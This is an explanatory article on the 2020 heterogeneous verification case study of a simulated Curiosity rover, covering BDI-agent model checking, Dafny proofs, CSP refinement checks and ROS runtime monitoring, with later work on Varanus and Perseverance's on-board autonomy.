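# Heterogeneous verification of a simulated Curiosity rover: the 2020 case study by Matt Luckcuck and colleagues

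## The rover, its mission and its software

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, the statement of what it should do. Heterogeneous verification does this with different techniques for different parts of the system, each chosen to suit its part. Robots are an obvious candidate for this approach because their control software is usually a collection of separate programs, and a program that turns a wheel has little in common with one that decides where to go next.

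Rafael Cardoso, Marie Farrell, Matt Luckcuck, Angelo Ferrando and Michael Fisher, all then at the University of Liverpool, tried heterogeneous verification on a simulated version of Curiosity, the NASA rover that has been exploring Mars since 2012. They published their eight-page paper, *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, at the 12th NASA Formal Methods symposium in May 2020.

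A message takes 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions, so a question and its answer take 8 to 48 minutes. A rover that made its own decisions could work faster and more flexibly. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that one of the main obstacles to this is the lack of sufficient assurance that the autonomous behaviour will work as expected. So they gave the simulated rover a decision-making program and set about verifying the software piece by piece.

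### Autonomy on the real rovers

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) generally send the real Curiosity a list of tasks, which it completes one at a time before sleeping to recharge, according to JPL's *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA’s Curiosity Picks Up New Skills* (2025). Recent additions give it slightly more autonomy. It can now communicate with a passing orbiter while it drives, moves its arm or takes pictures, and it can go to sleep early if it has finished the day's tasks.

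An older exception is AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), software that chooses rocks for the rover's laser spectrometer to analyse. AEGIS takes an image, outlines the rocks in it, discards unsafe or unsuitable targets, ranks the rest against criteria set by scientists, and points the instrument without waiting for instructions from Earth. It has been in routine use on Curiosity since May 2016 and had selected 596 targets there by 11 May 2026, by JPL's count. Its developers tested it extensively, in simulation and then on Mars. They published no formal verification of it, as Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues point out in *Verification for space robotics*, a later book chapter by an overlapping team.

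Perseverance, which landed in 2021, operates much more autonomously. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that on 5 October 2023 an on-board planner took over the timing of the rover's activities, which a ground team had previously fixed in advance. The planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that over 90% of the rover's driving is autonomous, although their breakdown by driving mode attributes about 75% of the distance to the mode in which it finds its own way round obstacles.

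In December 2025 JPL also handed over part of the Perseverance rover's route planning, which human planners normally do, to Claude models from the AI company Anthropic. The models analysed orbital images and slope data and laid out a path with waypoints. Engineers then ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

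A check like that needs a finished plan to replay. When software makes its choices on Mars, no such plan exists beforehand, and the rover might act in a very large number of ways. In *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2025) describes schedules that branch whenever an activity runs long or fails, which meant the planner's engineers had to reduce the possible outcomes to a finite number of tests. They began testing in October 2021, two years before the planner took over. They also used automatic code analysers, rehearsals on the ground and short trials on the rover, and they have seen very few anomalies in flight. The barrier that Cardoso and colleagues described in 2020 has therefore not kept autonomy off Mars, and JPL overcame it largely by testing. But testing does not cover the cases that nobody ran, and formal methods, which are mathematically based techniques for specifying and verifying software,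 can help with those.

### Why use several techniques

The case study uses model checking, theorem proving and runtime verification, which differ in what they cover. A model checker automatically searches every reachable state of a program, or of a simplified model of one, for a violation of a stated property. The result covers everything the model can do, but not behaviour the model omits, and the number of states can grow until the search runs out of memory. In theorem proving, the user describes both the system and the property in a logical language, then proves that the property follows from the description of the system. One proof can cover infinitely many cases, but it too applies only to the system as described. In runtime verification, a program called a monitor compares the system's actual behaviour with a formal specification, either while the system runs or from its logs. There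 is less worry about whether a model is faithful, and the monitor can stay in place as a safeguard after deployment, but its results don't apply to future runs.

Researchers had not spread their effort evenly across the three. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a survey that also has Fisher among its authors, looked at 156 papers from 2007 to 2018 and judged 63 to be in scope. They counted 32 uses of model checking, 3 of theorem proving and 3 of runtime monitoring. Another 8 combined different formal languages or approaches, which the survey calls integrated formal methods. (Some papers fall under more than one heading, and the search went only five pages deep in Google Scholar, so the numbers are a sample.)

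In their survey, Luckcuck and colleagues explain the imbalance mostly by convenience. Model checkers are automatic, and checking every state is easy to explain to people without a background in formal methods, whereas theorem provers are harder to master. Neither reason has much to do with whether model checking suits a given part of a robot. They also point to the "reality gap" between a model and the real world, and suggest using monitors to reduce it, especially alongside checks engineers make in advance.

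In the 2020 paper, Cardoso and colleagues give a practical reason for mixing techniques. A tool for verifying a decision-making program would generally not work on the messages passing between other programs, so they looked for a suitable tool for each, without claiming that their choices were the only suitable ones. In the later chapter, they add that formal verification is usually feasible only on an abstraction, while testing can use the real code. They therefore think that applying several methods to the same component gives more confidence in it. This is plausible, but the case study did not measure it.

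### The patrol and its simplifications

The simulated rover carries out an inspection patrol of three waypoints, A, B and C, starting from a point labelled o. It first initialises its wheels, arm and mast and waits for confirmation that all three are ready. It then drives from o to A, B and C in turn, and returns to A to repeat the round.

Two hazards, radiation and wind, can disrupt this ideal case. If a waypoint has a high level of radiation, the rover should skip it until the radiation has dropped to a safe level. The rover needs its arm and mast open to collect data, but it should keep them closed in high wind because opening them then is unsafe.

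Luckcuck and colleagues simplified the mission a lot. The rover has a small map in advance. They did not model the battery and assumed that the rover always has enough power to complete the patrol and operate its equipment. On the real Curiosity, power is a daily concern, and JPL's engineers budget for every device that draws on the batteries.

The simulation also omits some sensors, because including them would have meant simulating their data. The 2020 paper gives the rover's hand-lens camera as an example, while the later chapter, on a closely related version of the simulation, mentions chemical and weather sensors. Wind matters a lot in this mission, and the lack of weather sensors suggests that the wind readings do not come from a simulated version of Curiosity's own instruments.

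The largest simplification is the software. The simulated rover runs on ROS (Robot Operating System), which is widely used software for building a robot's control system out of separate programs that exchange messages. The real Curiosity does not run on ROS. JPL puts its flight software at about 3.8 million lines of code, and the case study examined none of it. Luckcuck and colleagues took their rover from The Construct, a website that teaches people to use ROS. The Construct built the model from data and 3D models that NASA released to the public. The body is fairly complete, with all six wheels, the suspension, an arm with four joints and a mast carrying a camera. It moves in Gazebo, a 3D simulator that also supplies the Martian ground.

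### From a decision to the wheels

In ROS, each separate program is a node. Nodes often communicate through named channels called topics. One node publishes messages on a topic, and any node that subscribes to the topic receives them. In The Construct's version, a human operated the rover remotely and made all the decisions. Cardoso and colleagues replaced the human operator with an agent.

Luckcuck and colleagues wrote the agent in GWENDOLEN, a programming language for BDI agents. BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions, which a program stores as data. Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings, desires are the states it should bring about, and intentions are the sequences of actions it has selected to do so. In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs from incoming data, works out its options, selects an intention and outputs an action.

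The programmer supplies plans for the agent to choose from. Each plan has a triggering event, a guard (a condition that must hold before the agent can use the plan) and a body that lists what to do. One plan in the later chapter's version is triggered when the agent comes to believe that a movement is complete. Its guard requires the agent to believe that it is patrolling waypoint A and that it is time to turn towards the next waypoint, and its body includes closing the mast. Such languages are appealing for verification partly because a record of the run can show which beliefs and plans led to which action.

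The rover's agent has four actions. Two open or close the arm and the mast. A third drives the wheels in a given direction at a given speed, for what the authors call a distance, though they measure it in seconds. The fourth is `move_to_waypoint`, and each use of it involves most of the system.

GWENDOLEN runs in Java, while ROS uses Python and C++, so the agent cannot directly call the code that moves the wheels. When the agent selects waypoint A, the action first goes to code that the authors call the agent's environment, which turns it into a ROS message. The rosbridge library then sends the message to ROS as JSON text over a WebSocket connection and publishes it on the topic for that action. The authors could have used the rosjava library instead, but it rebuilds parts of ROS in Java, and Cardoso and colleagues note that updating it for new versions of ROS can take a lot of work.

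On the ROS side, a client node for the wheels receives the instruction and sends it to a matching server node as a goal, meaning a task to complete. The standard ROS library `move_base` plans the path to A. The server publishes speed commands to the six wheels and always sets every wheel's speed to zero when the movement ends. The agent's environment subscribes to the relevant topics and turns incoming messages into perceptions, from which the agent can form the belief that it is at A.

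The client and server together make up an action library, and the authors built three, for the wheels, the arm and the mast. The Construct's original used ROS services, in which one node sends a request and another sends a reply. This works well enough for short jobs. An action library also takes a request and returns a result, but the client can get feedback during the task and can cancel it. The authors chose action libraries for this finer control. For example, if the radiation at A rose while the rover was driving there, an action library would let the rover call off the trip.

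The clients and servers also give Luckcuck and colleagues more to verify, since a goal might reach the wrong server or a result might never come back. They divided the verification according to the stages a command passes through. They checked the agent with AJPF, a model checker for agent programs, and its handling of data from the environment with Dafny, an automated program verifier. They modelled the clients and servers in the formal language CSP and checked the model with the tool FDR4. They also used ROSMonitoring to monitor messages between nodes in the running simulation.

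## Checking the rover's decisions

The agent makes all of the simulated rover's high-level choices, so a mistake in its program could send the rover somewhere unsafe even if every other node worked correctly. Cardoso and colleagues ran AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) on the agent program itself and used Dafny on a separate model of how the agent responds to wind, radiation and the state of its equipment.

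### Running the agent down every path

AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. Java programs run on a virtual machine, which is software that carries out their instructions. Java PathFinder has a special virtual machine that saves a backtrack point wherever the program could continue in more than one way. It follows one continuation as far as it goes, then returns to the backtrack point and tries another, until it has covered every possible run.

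A GWENDOLEN agent can go through the same process because the interpreter that runs it is a Java program. AJPF also has access to the interpreter's records of the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, so engineers can write properties about them. As Dennis, Fisher and colleagues explain in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), engineers who check a program directly don't have to translate it into a simplified model first, and the result applies to the real code. But direct checking is typically much slower than checking a model.

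Cardoso and colleagues print three of the properties they verified. The one for waypoint A is:

`□ ( A_rover move_to_waypoint(A) → ◇ B_rover at(A) )`

The letters A and B are used here for both operators and waypoints. The operator `A_rover` is true of an action if that action was the last thing the rover agent did to change its environment. The operator `B_rover` is true of a statement if the statement follows from the agent's stored beliefs. The arrow means "if ... then", the square means "at every moment from now on", and the diamond means "now or at some later moment". The full formula means that whenever the rover executes `move_to_waypoint(A)`, it will eventually believe that it is at A.

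The other two properties apply the same requirement to waypoints B and C. AJPF accepts only "ground" properties, in which every value is filled in, so each waypoint needs its own property. This adds little work with three waypoints, but when a team with some of the same members later used AJPF on a simulated Jackal rover, a single rule about inspecting waypoints became 12 properties, one for each waypoint.

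"Eventually" is also weak because it sets no deadline. The patrol returns to A on every round, so the rover could fail to reach A, carry on to B and C, reach A on the next round and still satisfy the property. The Jackal team noticed a similar problem. Their first property about inspecting waypoint 4 would hold even if the robot skipped that waypoint, as long as it inspected waypoint 5 afterwards, so they verified a second version about what the agent believed it had inspected.

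### Believing it is at A and being at A

The agent's belief may also be false. Cardoso and colleagues mention that one of the ways their rover controls its movement is dead reckoning, which estimates its position from how far it has moved. A rover whose wheels slip in sand could overestimate that distance. If the agent then receives a report that it has arrived, it will believe it is at A, and the property will hold wherever the rover really is.

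Dennis and colleagues deliberately check the agent's beliefs. They replace the ordinary safety property, that nothing bad ever happens, with the property that the agent never believes something bad is happening. They argue that an agent has a finite number of choices, while the effects of those choices in the real world are typically infinite. A model of the real world would also need many assumptions, which people relying on the result might not see. So they check the choices exhaustively and leave the effects to a separate analysis of the control system. They write that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its external effects.

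This division of labour is sensible if someone does the other half. The 2020 paper does not compare where the rover believed it was with where it actually was. The Jackal team made this kind of comparison in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022). They sent the robot to random places in a simulated nuclear waste store and used the simulator to find where it had actually stopped. Over 47 runs, it stopped an average of 21.4 cm from its goal. They had set the path planner to accept an error of up to 25 cm in each direction, so they concluded that the navigation met its specification. However, the worst run ended 43 cm away, which is more than that tolerance allows even on a diagonal.

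In the later book chapter's version of the Curiosity simulation, Cardoso and colleagues checked four properties of the same form, but replaced the belief that the rover is at a waypoint with the belief that it is patrolling it. These properties are even further from being statements about the rover's position.

### What the checker assumes about Mars

A model checker cannot run the agent on Mars or in the Gazebo simulator, so it needs a substitute for the messages the agent would receive. Dennis and colleagues recommend using the program to work out which perceptions the agent could receive, then having the checker try every combination. This avoids guessing how the world will behave, but it creates many states.

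If Cardoso and colleagues had done only this, their property would probably have failed. In one of the combinations, the report of arrival never comes, and an agent that relies on the report would never believe that it was at A. To prove the property, they would have to assume that a drive, once started, eventually ends with a report of arrival. They would need a similar assumption about radiation, because a rover that abandons a trip when the level at A rises will get there later only if the level falls again. Dennis and colleagues allow assumptions like these but want engineers to state them, and the rover paper does not state which ones it used.

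Archibald, Calder and colleagues observe in *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* that most methods for verifying BDI agents cover only some of the environments an agent could meet.

### Proving how the agent handles its readings

AJPF's property language is also limited to agent concepts such as beliefs, goals, actions and intentions. It suits checking what the agent will do once it believes there is radiation at B, but is much less suited to checking whether the software has turned a radiation reading of 7 into the right belief. (The Jackal team found that it does not handle decimal numbers well either.) Cardoso and colleagues therefore used Dafny for the interface between the agent and its environment.

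In Dafny, the programmer writes conditions into the code, and a built-in verifier tries to prove that the code always meets them. A precondition must be true when a piece of code starts, and a postcondition must be true when it finishes. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, write that most formal methods follow the pattern that if a program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, it will end in one that satisfies the postcondition. For example, code that calculates square roots might have the precondition that its input is not negative and the postcondition that its result squared equals the input.

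The verifier can't check a loop one pass at a time if it doesn't know how many passes there will be. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a condition that should be true before and after every pass. The verifier proves that the invariant is true before the first pass, and that if it is true at the start of a pass, it is also true at the end. The invariant is then true after every pass, however many there are. This is useful for a rover that keeps going round the same three waypoints.

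Dafny first translates the program and its conditions into Boogie, a simpler language designed for verification. This produces a set of proof obligations, which are logical formulas that must all be true for the program to meet its conditions. Z3, an automated theorem prover, then tries to prove each one. In these formulas, the wind speed is a symbol that stands for any value, so a single proof covers every possible wind speed.

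### Three conditions

The 2020 paper prints three of the Dafny conditions. The first is a postcondition, which Dafny marks with the word `ensures`:

`ensures (wheelsready && armready && mastready) == false ==> actions == []`

The three names in brackets are flags that the wheels, arm and mast modules switch on when they are ready, `&&` means "and", and `==>` means "implies". If any of the three modules is not ready, the list of actions that the agent returns must be empty. This matches the start of the mission, when the rover has to wait for all three. This is a safety property, so it only rules out bad behaviour and does not require the agent to do anything once the modules are ready. An agent that never acted would also pass.

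The second condition belongs to a method called `getEnvironment()`, which checks the wind and radiation at a waypoint and returns a status, `e`:

`ensures windspeed < 5 && radiation < 5 ==> e == Fine`

The condition says that if the wind and radiation readings are both below 5, the status must be "Fine". It doesn't restrict the status in any other case, because an implication is true whenever its first part is false. If the wind is 3 and the radiation is 7, for example, the method could return "Fine" or anything else and still satisfy the condition. A method that always returned "Fine", without looking at the readings, would also satisfy it.

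This condition stops the rover from being too cautious, but preventing recklessness would require the converse, that both readings are below 5 whenever the status is "Fine". Luckcuck and colleagues print only some of their conditions and keep the full model in a public code repository, so this condition alone doesn't show that their verification has a gap.

The third condition is a loop invariant in the method that represents the agent, `CuriosityAgent()`:

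`invariant !(current == B && env == Radiation)`

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rover must never be at B while the status is "Radiation". The authors put radiation at B to see how the rover would react, and wrote another method, `getRad()`, to make the radiation decay over time. The mission's radiation rule applies to every waypoint, but this invariant covers only B. Dafny also checks the invariant only at the start and end of each pass through the loop, so the code can break it temporarily in between.

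The invariant checks the reported status, not the radiation itself. If `getEnvironment()` always returned "Fine", the invariant would be true even with the rover at B in dangerous conditions. It therefore protects the rover only if something else guarantees that high radiation produces the right status. The method also returns only one status when wind and radiation are both high, and if that status were anything other than "Radiation", the invariant would not keep the rover away from B.

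### A model and a program

The two checks also apply to different things. AJPF ran the GWENDOLEN program that controls the simulated rover. Dafny cannot read GWENDOLEN, so the authors wrote a new model of the agent's decisions by hand and proved their conditions about that model. If the model correctly skips B but a mistake in the program sends the rover there, the proof will still succeed. The paper does not formally connect the model to the program. Cardoso and colleagues did use a runtime monitor to check one of the model's assumptions about its readings, but the agent could still decide differently from the model given the same readings.

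The paper reports no state counts, running times or defects found by either tool, so it is hard to tell how much larger the mission could have been before AJPF ran out of time or memory, or whether the verification led the authors to change anything. Yang and Holvoet (2022), in *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS*, make a related complaint about a companion paper on the link between GWENDOLEN and ROS. They accept that the link, together with AJPF, makes verified decisions feasible in ROS, but note that nobody had compared its performance with the traditional approach.

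### Luckcuck's case for inspectable decisions

AJPF could check the rover's decisions only because the authors had written them as explicit beliefs and plans. A few months after the case study, Luckcuck (2020) argued in a position paper, *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, that engineers should generally build autonomous systems this way. The paper offers five "recipes" for verifying such systems, and the first two are about how the systems make decisions.

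He distinguishes symbolic AI, which uses explicit statements and rules, from sub-symbolic AI, such as neural networks, which draws its knowledge from large amounts of data. The rover's BDI agent is symbolic. His first recipe is to give a system's executive decisions to symbolic components, because people can inspect these components and verify the choices they make. He notes that this is almost impossible with a human decision-maker and thinks it would be a waste not to do it here. In one of his examples, researchers used AJPF to check that a BDI agent in charge of a pilotless aircraft always followed the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air, much as an examiner might check a human pilot. He acknowledges that such checks assume the sensors are correct, and suggests monitoring the running system as well.

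The second recipe is for components that learn. Luckcuck would pair each one with a governor, a component that keeps its output within safe limits and can stop a bad output from reaching the rest of the system. He would not connect a learning component directly to a robot's motors or let it make the robot's executive decisions. Suppose a driverless car's image classifier keeps switching between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" when someone is pushing a bicycle. A governor could make the car slow down and prepare to stop if the classifier had not settled on one label within a given time.

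Luckcuck admits that somebody has to write all the rules for symbolic components, and that some problems, such as recognising a pedestrian, are very hard to express as rules. Even for the rover's simple wind rule, someone had to choose the number 5. Dafny can prove that a program applies this limit, but that doesn't show that 5 is safe. Luckcuck suggests combining symbolic and learned AI, for example by using a symbolic planner with a learned vision system, so that fewer components are difficult to inspect.

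I̶t is a good answer as far as it goes, but the symbolic part still has to act on what the learned part reports.

A verified agent that receives the wrong label will make a decision that is correct for that label but not necessarily for the actual situation, just as the rover can satisfy its property while it is somewhere other than A. The governor in the bicycle example would catch a classifier that kept changing its label, but not one that quickly settled on the wrong label with high confidence.

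Engineers have not always divided the work as Luckcuck suggests. In JPL's trial of Claude models on Perseverance, learned models planned the route, a task he would rather give to a symbolic component. The engineers' check of the finished plan was similar to what a governor does, but a governor has to work while the robot is running. For robots that use ROS, one of the tools Luckcuck proposes is ROSMonitoring, which can drop messages that violate a formal specification before they reach the next node.

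## Checking the messages and the running system

The rover can carry out a correct decision incorrectly. AJPF works only on agent programs, so Cardoso and colleagues needed another way to check the client and server nodes that execute the agent's instructions. They modelled these nodes in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a formal language for describing sequences of events, and then monitored messages in the running simulation.

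### Modelling the clients and servers

A CSP model consists of processes, and each process describes which events can happen and in what order. An event can be anything the modeller wants to track, such as a client sending a goal. For example, this process performs the event `goal`, then the event `result`, and then ends:

`goal → result → SKIP`

The authors built their model from the rover's ROS code. They wrote one file for each client and server pair (wheels, arm and mast) and a fourth for the behaviour that all action library servers share. They then used the model checker FDR4 to check three properties:

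- When a client sends a goal, the correct server starts to execute it.
- When a client sends a goal, it eventually receives a result from the server.
- When the agent instructs a client to perform an action, the agent receives a signal that the server is ready and, eventually, a result.

These results apply to the model, which may differ from the code. CSP processes communicate by performing the same event at the same time, so no message can get lost or delayed between them. ROS nodes send messages through buffers, so a CSP model includes late or missing messages only if the modeller adds them. The authors do not say whether they did, or how the model treats a cancelled goal, although cancellation was one of their reasons for choosing action libraries.

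### What "eventually" requires

FDR4 takes a specification and a system, both written as CSP processes, and checks whether the system refines the specification, meaning that the specification can do everything the system can do. It compares the initial states of the two processes, then every pair of states they can reach together. If it finds a mismatch, it can reconstruct the events that led there, as Cocotec's *Refinement Checking*, a page of the FDR4 manual, explains. If it checks every pair without finding a mismatch, the refinement holds.

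The simplest version of this check compares only traces, which are sequences of events. The specification `goal → result → SKIP` allows three sequences of its two events: the empty sequence, `goal` alone, and `goal` followed by `result`. A server that sent a result before receiving a goal would fail, but one that accepted a goal and then froze would pass, because `goal` alone is allowed. A process that never does anything passes every check of this kind, according to the University of Oxford's *CSP Refinement*, part of the manual for an earlier version of FDR.

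FDR can also compare which events the processes can refuse. After `goal`, the specification cannot refuse `result`, but the frozen server can, so the server fails the check. This comparison misses a server that accepts the goal and then loops internally forever, because that server never reaches a stable state in which FDR could record a refusal. A third comparison, called failures-divergences, also catches these endless loops.

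| Behaviour of the server | Traces only | Traces and refusals | Failures-divergences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a result before any goal | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Accepts a goal, then freezes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Accepts a goal, then loops internally for ever | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Even the third comparison cannot check some "eventually" properties. In *On the Limits of Refinement-Testing for Model-Checking CSP*, Murray notes that a refinement check can express the simple requirement that an event must eventually occur. But he proves that no refinement check in the standard models suited to FDR can express certain requirements that depend on fairness, which is roughly the assumption that something that keeps being possible will eventually happen.

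This could matter for the rover because an action library server can send feedback during a task. If the model lets the server send feedback any number of times before the result, then in one possible run it sends feedback forever and never sends a result. The property would then fail, even if every real drive ends. The modeller could limit the feedback or leave it out, but this would build into the model the assumption that drives end.

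### The line in the paper

Cardoso and colleagues print one line of CSP, which they present as an example of the property that a client eventually receives a result:

`send_goal_arm?_ → executeGoal.arm → SKIP`

The question mark and underscore stand for any value, so the line covers any goal the arm client might send. The next event is `executeGoal.arm`, and then the process ends. No event represents a result, so the line, read literally, describes the other property, that a goal starts on the correct server.

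The line could still be about results if `executeGoal.arm` stands for the whole task, including the reply, but the authors do not define the event in the paper or say which comparison they used in FDR4. If they compared only traces, an arm server that accepted a goal and then froze would pass. The line may be only part of the check (the full CSP files are in the authors' public repository), but by itself it does not show that the arm client always gets a result.

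### Placing a monitor between two nodes

The ROS nodes are written in C++ and Python, and Cardoso and colleagues considered it infeasible to verify that code formally. They could still use ROSMonitoring to check the messages the nodes sent.

*ROSMonitoring* (Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) explains the tool with two simple nodes. A "talker" publishes the message "hello" on a topic called `chatter`, and a "listener" subscribes to that topic. The user names the topic in a configuration file, and the tool changes the talker's launch settings so that it publishes on `chatter_mon` instead. The listener would then receive nothing, so the tool also generates a monitor, a node that subscribes to `chatter_mon` and can republish the messages on `chatter`.

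The monitor checks messages using an oracle, a separate program that contains the formal specification. The monitor converts each message to JSON, sends it to the oracle and waits for a verdict. In filter mode, it republishes the messages that satisfy the specification and discards the rest. It can also publish a warning that identifies the message and the property it violated. If the user only wants a log, the monitor can record messages without intercepting them.

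Keeping the oracle separate lets users choose their specification language. For the rover, Luckcuck and colleagues used Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), in which the user describes acceptable sequences of events.

Sending every message to an oracle takes time. Ferrando and colleagues measured this with ten nodes, each publishing on its own topic. At 1,000 messages per second in total, the monitors had almost no effect. At 5,000, a single monitor made the system almost four times slower, but ten monitors cut the overhead to about 9%. At 10,000, even ten monitors could not keep up. Occasional drive commands produce far fewer messages per second, but a robot with many fast sensors might reach these rates.

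### Checking wind and radiation

Cardoso and colleagues used ROSMonitoring to test whether the running system satisfied the assumptions in their Dafny model. The monitor checks that if the wind and radiation readings are both below 5, the status of the environment is "Fine". It also checks the readings themselves. This is the rule for wind:

`wind_speed(_) >> wind_speed_at_least(0)*`

The part before `>>` selects the wind messages, and the part after it requires each message's value to be at least 0. The authors describe this as checking that the values are "always positive", but the rule also allows zero, which is sensible for wind.

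This rule covers a case that the Dafny condition handles badly. Suppose a broken sensor reports a wind speed of −1. Since −1 is less than 5, the condition treats the wind as calm, and if radiation is also low, it requires the status to be "Fine". The rover could then open its mast in a storm even though the proof was correct. The monitor would catch this impossible reading, but it would miss a sensor stuck at 2, because 2 is an ordinary wind speed.

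The monitor also has the same weakness as the Dafny condition, because its rule, as the authors describe it, allows a status of "Fine" when radiation is high.

Luckcuck and colleagues also had to express the Dafny condition in RML. The Dafny version uses "less than 5", while the RML code refers to readings "up to 4". These mean the same thing for whole numbers, but a reading of 4.5 is below 5 and above 4. The authors describe the Dafny model's inputs as discrete, so the difference probably didn't matter in their simulation, but it could with a real wind sensor.

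Cardoso and colleagues write that the monitor bridges the gap between the Dafny model and the real environment, but in the case study that environment was a simulation. The monitor could show that the model's assumptions were wrong for the simulated rover, but neither the model nor the monitor was tested against real conditions on Mars, such as wind.

### A speed limit for the wheels

In the later book chapter, Cardoso and colleagues use a monitor to stop dangerous commands. The agent sends its drive commands on the topic `wheels_control`, and the monitor intercepts each one before it reaches the wheels client. The monitor allows turns at speeds up to 10 and straight moves, forward or backward, at speeds up to 15, and discards faster ones.

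The authors call these limits arbitrary and say they based them on testing. Ferrando and colleagues, who used the same example with a human sending the commands, say the limits were meant to keep the rover from rolling over.

The monitor may not limit how fast the rover reverses. In the chapter, the agent gives backward speeds as negative numbers, but the RML rule that Ferrando and colleagues print for moving backward sets only an upper limit of 15. Any negative speed, such as −40, would pass unless something removes the minus sign first.

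If the monitor discards a command, the wheels client never receives it and never sends a goal, so the agent never gets a result. This would break the property that an instruction from the agent eventually leads to a result, even if FDR4 had verified the property on a model without the monitor. The agent needs to find out that its command failed. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that the agent could use the error to adapt its plan, but they do not demonstrate this in the chapter.

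### What a monitor misses

A monitor checks only the current run, and only the messages it can observe, whereas FDR4 covers every run of its model. The speed monitor reads the command sent to the wheels client, so it would not detect a faulty server turning the wheels faster than commanded. The 2020 version of ROSMonitoring could monitor ROS topics but not services. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) adds support for services. The new monitor sends each request to the oracle, calls the service only if the request passes, and then sends the response to the oracle too.

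"Eventually" is a problem here as well, because no finite run can prove the property false. A client that has waited ten minutes for a result might still receive it in the eleventh. The user has to replace "eventually" with a deadline before a monitor can report a violation.

### Reusing a CSP model as a monitor

Rewriting a verified property for a monitor takes work and can introduce mistakes. Some of the case study's authors have since developed ways to avoid this rewriting. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* generates monitors automatically from contracts, and the tool in *Varanus* (Luckcuck, Ferrando and Faruq, 2025) uses a CSP model directly to monitor a robot.

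Varanus uses FDR to read the CSP model, then builds its own map of the model's states and the events that lead from one to another. As each event arrives from the robot, Varanus checks whether the current state allows it. If so, Varanus moves to the next state. If the model includes the event but does not allow it in that state, Varanus reports a failure and lists the events it would have accepted.

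A robot may also produce events that do not appear in the model. In strict mode, Varanus treats these as errors, on the assumption that the model describes everything the robot should do. In permissive mode, it ignores them, which suits a model that covers only part of the robot's behaviour. The user may have to write a file that matches the robot's event names to those in the model.

Luckcuck and colleagues tested Varanus on a simulated rover that inspects five waypoints in a nuclear waste store. If the rover detects high or medium radiation, it should return to the entrance, which is waypoint 0. They recorded a normal patrol of 243 events, and Varanus passed it in about 0.39 seconds, including the time to build the monitor. They then put three faults into the recording:

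- The rover carried on after a high radiation reading. Varanus stopped at event 51 and gave the return to waypoint 0 as the expected move.
- The rover moved to waypoint 1 before the command to inspect it. Varanus stopped at event 49.
- The rover received a command to inspect waypoint 3 but moved to waypoint 5. Varanus stopped at event 121.

Each event took about 0.0004 seconds to check. Luckcuck and colleagues also ran stress tests on artificial models in which every state led to every other state. The time to build a monitor grew roughly in line with the model's size. The time per event stayed roughly constant as recordings got longer, and remained below 0.004 seconds with 10,000 states and 50,000 events. This is fast enough for many robots. However, three planted faults are a small test of how well Varanus finds real ones.

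Varanus accepts only deterministic models. This restriction matters when the model contains events that the monitor cannot observe. If such an event may or may not have happened, Varanus cannot determine which state the robot is in or whether the robot's next action is allowed. Varanus checks for this problem at the start and does not run if it finds it. It also depends on FDR, which is not available for computers with ARM processors.

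All the published tests were offline, using recorded or generated events. Varanus can also monitor a robot while it runs, but Luckcuck and colleagues found it difficult to connect it to their simulated rover and left this for future work. They plan to link Varanus to ROSMonitoring, which already intercepts messages in ROS.

Varanus would not detect the frozen server either. It checks whether the events so far form an allowed sequence, much as FDR does when it compares traces. If the arm server accepted a goal and then froze, Varanus would keep waiting for the next event without reporting a failure.

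## How the results were linked, then and later

In 2020, Cardoso and colleagues linked their results informally. They used their formal models to decide what the monitors should check, and turned a condition from the Dafny model into a monitor for wind and radiation. They presented all the evidence together as a basis for trusting the rover, but people had to judge what it showed as a whole. They did not develop a framework for linking the results, leaving that to future work.

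*Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, a later paper by Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, shares two authors with the 2020 study and states that the study "does explicitly link the verification artifacts produced". The sentence contrasts the study with the later paper's own work, so a "not" is almost certainly missing.

### One rule through four checks

The mission requires the rover to stay away from B while radiation there is high. A person has to fill several gaps to derive that rule from the printed properties.

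The rule starts with a radiation reading. The monitor would report a negative value as impossible, but someone has to trust that the sensor is accurate. The software then has to turn a high reading into the status "Radiation". Neither the monitor nor the printed Dafny condition requires this, because both specify only when the status must be "Fine". Someone would have to read the code to check that it sets "Radiation" correctly.

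Dafny's loop invariant is the only printed property that forbids the rover from being at B while the status is "Radiation". But it applies to a model written by hand, so a person has to compare the model's decisions with those of the GWENDOLEN program. AJPF did check the program, but its three printed properties only concern what happens after the rover sets off for a waypoint. They don't restrict when it may set off for B. AJPF can express properties about beliefs and actions, so adding such a restriction looks feasible.

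If the agent correctly skips B and sends the rover from A to C, the CSP results support the claim that the instruction reaches the wheels server and that a result comes back. They don't cover the route, which the `move_base` library plans, and no printed property rules out a path that passes close to B.

The rule about wind has even less support. No printed property covers closing the mast or the arm in high wind, although the mission requires both.

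### What the authors took from it

Cardoso and colleagues draw mostly practical lessons. One is to match each technique to its part of the system. They also highlight monitors, which could check the C++ and Python nodes when proving the code correct was not feasible. They planned to investigate other tools that might have worked as well.

### Contracts between nodes

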